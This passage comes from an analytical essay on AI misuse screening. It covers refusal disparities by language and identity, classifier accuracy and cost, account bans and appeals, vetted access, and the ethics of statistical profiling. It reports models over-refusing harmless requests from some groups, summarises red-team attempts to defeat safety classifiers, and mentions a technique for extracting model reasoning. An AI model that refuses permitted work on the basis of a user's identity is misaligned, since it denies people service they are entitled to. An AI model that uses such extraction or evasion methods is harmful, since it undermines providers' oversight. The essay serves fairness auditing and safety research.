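| Grok 4.3 | Chinese, 19.3% | English, 35.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | English, 11.8% | French, 27.6% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | Swahili, 9.2% | Chinese, 22.9% |

Chance alone would produce gaps of about two to four points in these models. Haiku refuses Chinese speakers more than Spanish speakers, though probably nobody at Anthropic decided that it should, and Grok does the opposite with Chinese. An average over many models would hide both differences.

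The language a model refuses most often can also depend on the task. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English, most of them about race or ethnicity, but refused none of the same prompts in Swahili. The GPT-5.6 model in the table refused prompts in Swahili most often. These results don't conflict, because the model versions and the prompts both differ, but neither result would reliably predict how the next model will behave.

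### Where the differences come from

The best-supported cause is biased labels. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a later study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A classifier trained on their ratings would reproduce this bias even if race was never mentioned.

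Safety training can have the same effect even if every label is correct. If the word "Muslim" appears mostly in abusive examples, a classifier may learn to treat the word itself as a warning sign. In 2024, Chehbouni and colleagues found that Llama 2 refused harmless prompts with Muslim-associated names far more often than those with white-associated names, according to Kashif and colleagues. Balanced examples would help, but developers can only add them for groups they have thought of.

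Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may add to the problem by discouraging a model from answering people it might misinform. That would fit Claude's tendency to tell villagers that a question was outside their experience. They had no access to Claude's training, so this is only a conjecture.

Some apparent refusals happen because a model is bad at the language. PowerBench counted any response that failed to engage with a request as a refusal, and by that measure Nemotron 3.5 Lightning refused 86% of requests in Swahili and 8% in English. Its Swahili was so poor that Martorell and colleagues left it out of the language comparison. A classifier that reads Swahili badly may block Swahili speakers' harmless requests and also let harmful ones through. More data in the language would fix this, but rebalancing the safety examples probably wouldn't.

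### From a refused answer to a banned account

None of these experiments measured bans, which take away a user's whole account. A refused user can still rephrase the question or ask another model. Most users also never tell a chatbot their race or nationality, especially not in a five-sentence autobiography like the ones Li and colleagues used.

Stated identities are becoming less artificial, though. ChatGPT can remember personal details from earlier conversations, and a provider knows the country of a user's phone number. If the provider gives that country to a model that reviews accounts, it recreates the set-up in PowerBench. Anthropic already uses Claude models as classifiers, and they could share the associations of the models that answer users. Whether they do is unknown, because outsiders can test Claude's answers much more easily than Anthropic's classifiers.

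Small differences in false-flag rates can also grow when a provider judges whole accounts. Suppose it reviews every account that gets at least five flags in 100 requests, and each harmless request from most users has a 1% chance of being flagged. About 0.34% of innocent users would face a review. If the chance is 1.5% for users from one country, about 1.8% of them would, or five times as many. This assumes that flags are independent, but in practice they would cluster in accounts that deal with sensitive subjects.

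### A test with paired requests

A provider can test whether identity affects its screening by changing only the identity. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) states the principle that two requests that are identical except for a sensitive attribute should get the same output. This is too strict for open-ended answers, since a model rarely writes the same thing twice. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) requires only similar behaviour on the task, and proposes training models to meet that standard. For misuse screening, the provider would compare decisions to answer, block or flag.

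The test could work as follows:

1. Collect several thousand realistic requests, some harmless and some harmful, and have people who know nothing about the senders decide which are which.
2. Make copies that differ only in one cue, such as the country on the account, the user's name, a stated nationality or the dialect. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) used this design with eight combinations of age, gender, and US-born or immigrant status.
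3. Run every copy through the whole system, including the classifiers and the account review, and record every outcome, such as a weaker answer or a demand for identification.
4. Send some requests twice with no change at all, to see how often the decision changes by chance.
5. For each version, report the share of harmless requests that the system blocked and the share of harmful ones that it let through.

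The last step requires both numbers. If a provider reported only how often it blocked each group, the extra help with crimes that GPT-4o gave non-white users would look like favorable treatment.

Many audits of bias discard refusals and score only the remaining answers. Kashif and colleagues included the refusals and ran seven common scoring tools on them. None identified the gap in refusals between North Koreans and Americans. One tool gave North Koreans a worse score, but only because its list of offensive terms included "can", which it found in "I can't". Each tool looked at one response at a time, and a single polite refusal doesn't show that another group is refused less often.

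Counting refusals takes care. An initial search for phrases such as "I can't" missed 20 refusals to North Korean prompts because Llama's output used a curly apostrophe. In that dataset, the mistake reduced the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.76 to 1.15.

The test needs many requests when errors are rare. A provider would need up to about 80,000 harmless requests in each version to reliably distinguish a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.15%. That would be expensive for an academic, but it is a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Languages are harder to compare than countries or names, because a translation can change how dangerous a request sounds.

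A difference between versions shows that identity affected the result, but not that the provider was wrong to allow it, since misuse rates may differ between groups. The provider would know how much weight its system gives to nationality and could decide whether that is justified, instead of leaving it to the training data.

A system can pass the test and still treat a group worse. The Dutch student finance agency's score would have passed, because it had no field for origin that a tester could change. A classifier might also treat all questions about evading internet censorship as suspicious, whoever asks them, and so flag many more Iranians than Norwegians. To detect this, the provider would also have to take random samples of real requests from each country, have people judge them, and compare how often it had blocked harmless ones.

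## Whether screening by conduct assesses the individual

The army in 1942 had to guess who was loyal, because nobody can observe loyalty directly. An AI provider looks for misuse, which usually leaves a written record on the provider's own computers. This is the most important difference between *Korematsu* and misuse screening. But what people type does not always reveal why they typed it, and providers do not examine every record with the same care.

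### From one request to an appeal

Suppose a freelance security tester in Nairobi asks Claude for a program that exploits a flaw in a hospital's patient database. At Anthropic, the case might go through five stages:

1. A classifier scores the exchange. If the score is high enough, Claude stops, or a weaker model answers instead.
2. Software summarises her other conversations. She has asked about the same flaw at five other hospitals, as a tester with six clients would, but so would a ransomware gang choosing a victim.
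3. A member of staff reads the summaries. She once pasted in a contract with one of the hospitals, but anyone can forge a contract.
4. Anthropic closes her account, which it can do on suspicion alone.
5. She appeals, and can put her case to a person for the first time.

Closing her account involves a judgement about her, unlike blocking one answer at the first stage, and Anthropic may close it before hearing from her. The right decision also depends on a fact outside the conversation, because Anthropic's Usage Policy allows such tests if the system's owner has authorised them. Still, she should get her account back if she can prove that the hospitals hired her, whereas Fred Korematsu could not have shown the army anything that would have exempted him.

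Screening by conduct assumes that the provider examines what users do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback, which about 50,000 people used. For business customers that don't let Anthropic keep their data, it is introducing a system that stores conversations in the customer's own cloud account, where by default the customer's staff do any human review, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. An employee whom the system flags may then have to explain herself to her employer rather than to Anthropic.

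### Accuracy and cost

Anthropic has published detailed results for the classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable, and generated artificial training examples from it. They trained one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which presents the successor, reports that the first version refused 0.38% of real requests and added 23% to computing costs.

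The successor evaluates the request and the answer together, because some answers look harmless without the question. A probe first monitors the model's internal activity as it writes, with almost no extra computation, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The system refuses if a weighted average of the two scores is too high. The published design does not use the user's name or country.

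Cunningham and colleagues had people try to get four versions to answer eight forbidden questions. They counted a serious flaw when a single method got answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Version | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious flaws found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
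| One check on both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in overhead matters most for the comparison with 1942. If the system in the first row has the same 23% overhead as the original system, the one in the last row adds less than 1%. A provider can therefore hardly claim that checking everyone's conduct for this kind of misuse is impractical.

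The evidence on detection is less clear. The last version had one flaw and the third had five, a difference that could easily be luck. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found methods that defeated the third version on every question, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. In a separate test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, about 1.4% got past the best probe. Nobody knows what share of real misusers Anthropic catches, and these figures don't measure it.

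The 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals, so the system wrongly refuses at most about one request in 2,000. The improvement is much smaller when measured against the researchers' own rebuilt version of the older design, which refused 0.073%, than against the original 0.38%. The average also doesn't show how refusals vary between users. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, so a chemist would probably get far more refusals than a novelist.

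Broader safeguards probably interrupt people more. Verdict reported that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 triggered in less than 5% of sessions at launch. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% figure, because it is only an upper limit and a session contains many requests. The founder of a company that directs customers' requests to different models told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

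In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards, which then switched users to a weaker model about 85% less often in its tests, mainly on health and educational questions (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The next month it announced about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for Fable 5.1. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that let the model look for software vulnerabilities but not write code to exploit them. Whether a blocked request counts as a mistake therefore depends on the provider's rules as well as its classifier's accuracy.

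### Eleven million bans

The table shows the latest ban and appeal figures, from Anthropic (2026), alongside those from its reports of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
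| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its staff may have become more willing to correct them. The totals are consistent with either explanation.

The 10.6% is not a false positive rate, which would be the number of wrongful bans, including those nobody appealed, divided by the number of innocent users, most of whom were never banned. With 300 million innocent users, a number chosen only for illustration, the rate would be 0.014% if the 42,000 overturned bans were the only mistakes. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million people, and the rate would be 0.4%.

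A successful appeal does not prove that the user was innocent. Huxiu's short history of Claude bans describes an appeal template that circulated on a Chinese forum in 2024, in which the writer claims to be an American who had to use Claude through a proxy during a business trip to China. One forum member used it to recover an old account. Some users who were correctly banned had broken only the rule on supported regions, so a correct ban is not proof of harm.

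Anthropic could estimate its error rate by having staff re-examine a few thousand bans chosen at random, including ones that nobody appealed.

The totals also show how little human attention most bans can get. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day. Reading each one for five minutes would take more than 650 people working eight hours a day, including weekends, so software presumably decides most cases. This may be good enough for obvious spam, but Huxiu also describes a paying user who lost his account after more than a year. He opened another, which Anthropic banned within a minute. Anthropic then restored the first account with an apology. He subscribed again with the same card and connection and had no trouble, but he never learned why he had been banned.

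Individual review is more realistic for appeals. There were about 2,200 appeals a day, so 46 people could spend ten minutes on each. Some users waited months for an answer, while another got his account back after writing only "I use it for coding."

### What the conversation leaves out

Two virologists, one developing a vaccine and the other a weapon, might ask a model the same questions for weeks. A classifier, however accurate, cannot tell them apart using evidence that is equally likely from both. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explains that Fable therefore blocks professional biology and drug development for everyone, and sends researchers to the company's Opus models. This treats the two virologists equally, but it keeps a whole profession from using one of Anthropic's best models for its work.

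Anthropic separates cybersecurity tasks by how likely they are to be innocent. An earlier version of its rules, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, listed writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk among activities with almost no defensive use, and blocked them without offering exceptions. Users could apply to have other blocks adjusted, such as those on testing a client's network. Conduct is fairly good evidence of misuse in the first kind of case, but whether a network test is legitimate depends on who the client is and what the client agreed to.

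A company can also learn little from one account's conduct when people divide the work among many accounts, as in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax averaged only about 670 exchanges on each of some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic can find such a campaign by linking accounts that send similar requests or pay in the same way. It then judges each account partly by the accounts linked to it, and a student who innocently bought access from the same reseller may lose hers. However, the accounts are linked by how they behaved, and the student's own requests would help to clear her.

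Anthropic's newer distillation detector works in two stages and has a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to Huxiu. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, some less than two hours after they began. It has also made distillation harder without identifying suspects. Since Fable 5.1's release, new API accounts cannot edit Claude's earlier messages while keeping the record of its reasoning, a known way to extract that reasoning. The restriction will apply to every account on future models.

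### Vetted access

A provider that cannot tell the virologists apart by their questions can ask who employs them and what their laboratory does. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. OpenAI wants to separate credible users from people "without a legitimate scientific need". For cybersecurity access, it considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely (*Trusted Access for Cyber*). Individuals must also pass a government ID check (Biometric Update, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*).

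Anthropic asks for more specific proof before it lets a firm use Claude to attack clients' systems with their permission. Either a recent public credit for finding a software flaw or a recognised testing accreditation is enough. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its services, and supply a recent client reference, redacted report or similar document. Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two weeks, though demand has caused delays. Decisions about defensive work should take two days. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude blocked a security researcher one morning and that Anthropic approved him three hours later, apparently because he had published work tied to an organisation.

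Information about what applicants have done and why they need the model is better evidence than a passport, but it often concerns the institution more than the person. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval covers every user. For the more dangerous tiers, only members of the named testing team get access, and the employer must confirm that it runs background checks. A careful freelancer without an organisation cannot apply for those tiers.

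None of these published criteria mentions nationality, but access can depend heavily on where an institution is. OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, only to companies in the United States (The Next Web, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*). Two months later, it opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). Its separate plan for academic laboratories still accepts only US universities (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). A Chinese postdoctoral researcher in Boston could get access through that plan, but an American doing the same work in Munich could get access only if her university applied by the institutional route.

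Claude Mythos 5.1 was likewise released only to a set of US organisations in September 2026. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit more partners at home and abroad. Anthropic now offers the newer Mythos 5.2 to "vetted organizations" through its verification programmes (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). The government helps review the most sensitive applications, which could introduce a preference by nationality that does not appear in the published criteria.

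The required evidence may also be easier to get in some countries. Two of the accreditations Anthropic lists, FedRAMP and CHECK, come from American and British government schemes. Testers in Lagos and London can both earn credit for finding a flaw, but the professional certificates may cost the tester in Lagos a much larger share of her income. A provider has good reason to prefer evidence it can verify, and Anthropic does accept several alternatives. To find out whether the criteria favour some nationalities in practice, each company would have to compare approval rates for similarly experienced applicants from different countries.

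### Is all evidence about other people?

Anthropic relies on generalisations even after reading the tester's contract and checking her certificates. It trusts certified testers because most of them are honest, and it distrusts people who ask for ransomware because few honest people ask for it. *Differences That Make a Difference* (Hinsch 2022) defines statistical profiling as estimating what individuals will do from the group they can be assigned to. Screening by conduct fits this definition, because people who send similar requests are also a group.

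The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that evidence we call individual is usually statistical. Liu and Liang (2020) illustrate this with someone who calls another person "sweetie". The word seems to be direct evidence that the two are a couple, but it is evidence only because people who aren't couples seldom use it. Schauer called a generalisation "nonspurious" if it has a real statistical basis, even when it is wrong about many people. If Russians misused Claude more often than Canadians, nationality would be the same kind of evidence as a suspicious request, though much weaker.

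The objection is weaker against a classifier that judges only the content of an answer. If Claude starts to explain how to make a nerve agent, Anthropic can stop the answer without predicting anything about the user. Anthropic also trained its constitutional classifiers mainly on artificial examples written to fit a set of rules, not on records of which users turned out to be criminals. The objection applies fully when Anthropic infers from a person's requests that she is dangerous and closes her account.

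The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that individual judgements can use statistics. On his account, treating people as individuals means basing decisions on the right kind and amount of evidence about them. The account explains much of what was wrong in 1942, when the army ignored evidence that the FBI and naval intelligence had or could have gathered. But it also implies that a provider may be treating users less as individuals if it leaves nationality out of its score when nationality is informative. And it implies that the army would have had a better excuse if no other evidence had been available, although Korematsu would have been just as innocent.

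Benjamin Eidelson, a Harvard law professor, offers a different answer. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) he argues that the duty to treat people as individuals allows generalisations but requires recognition respect, which means taking proper account of a morally important fact about someone. Here, the fact is that she is an autonomous person who shapes her own life. A decision-maker should therefore give due weight to how she has used her agency, and should not treat her future choices as already settled.

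A score based on requests has an advantage by Eidelson's standard, because people choose what to ask. It loses some of that advantage if it also picks up their dialect or spelling, as some of the filters in the experiments did. The tester's request reflects her choice of profession, so a provider that counted it against her without considering her explanation would give that choice too little weight. Appeals matter for this reason as well as for accuracy. A permanent ban for one bad request would also be hard to defend, because it assumes the user will never behave differently.

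A ban based on nationality alone does much worse, because it gives no weight to anything a Russian exile has done, including leaving Russia. Using nationality alongside conduct is harder to judge. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson argues that even racial inferences need not be disrespectful, and that respect can sometimes require them. For example, a provider that knew a user was Uyghur might have better reason to read her questions about avoiding surveillance as an attempt to protect herself.

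Suppose two users have sent the same suspicious requests, and the provider bans only the one whose nationality pushes his score over the limit. The provider may have given full weight to both users' choices, so Eidelson's principle does not clearly forbid the ban. Lippert-Rasmussen's account might even favour it if the difference in misuse rates is real. The banned user still has a reasonable complaint, but it is about equality, because the other user did the same thing and kept her account.
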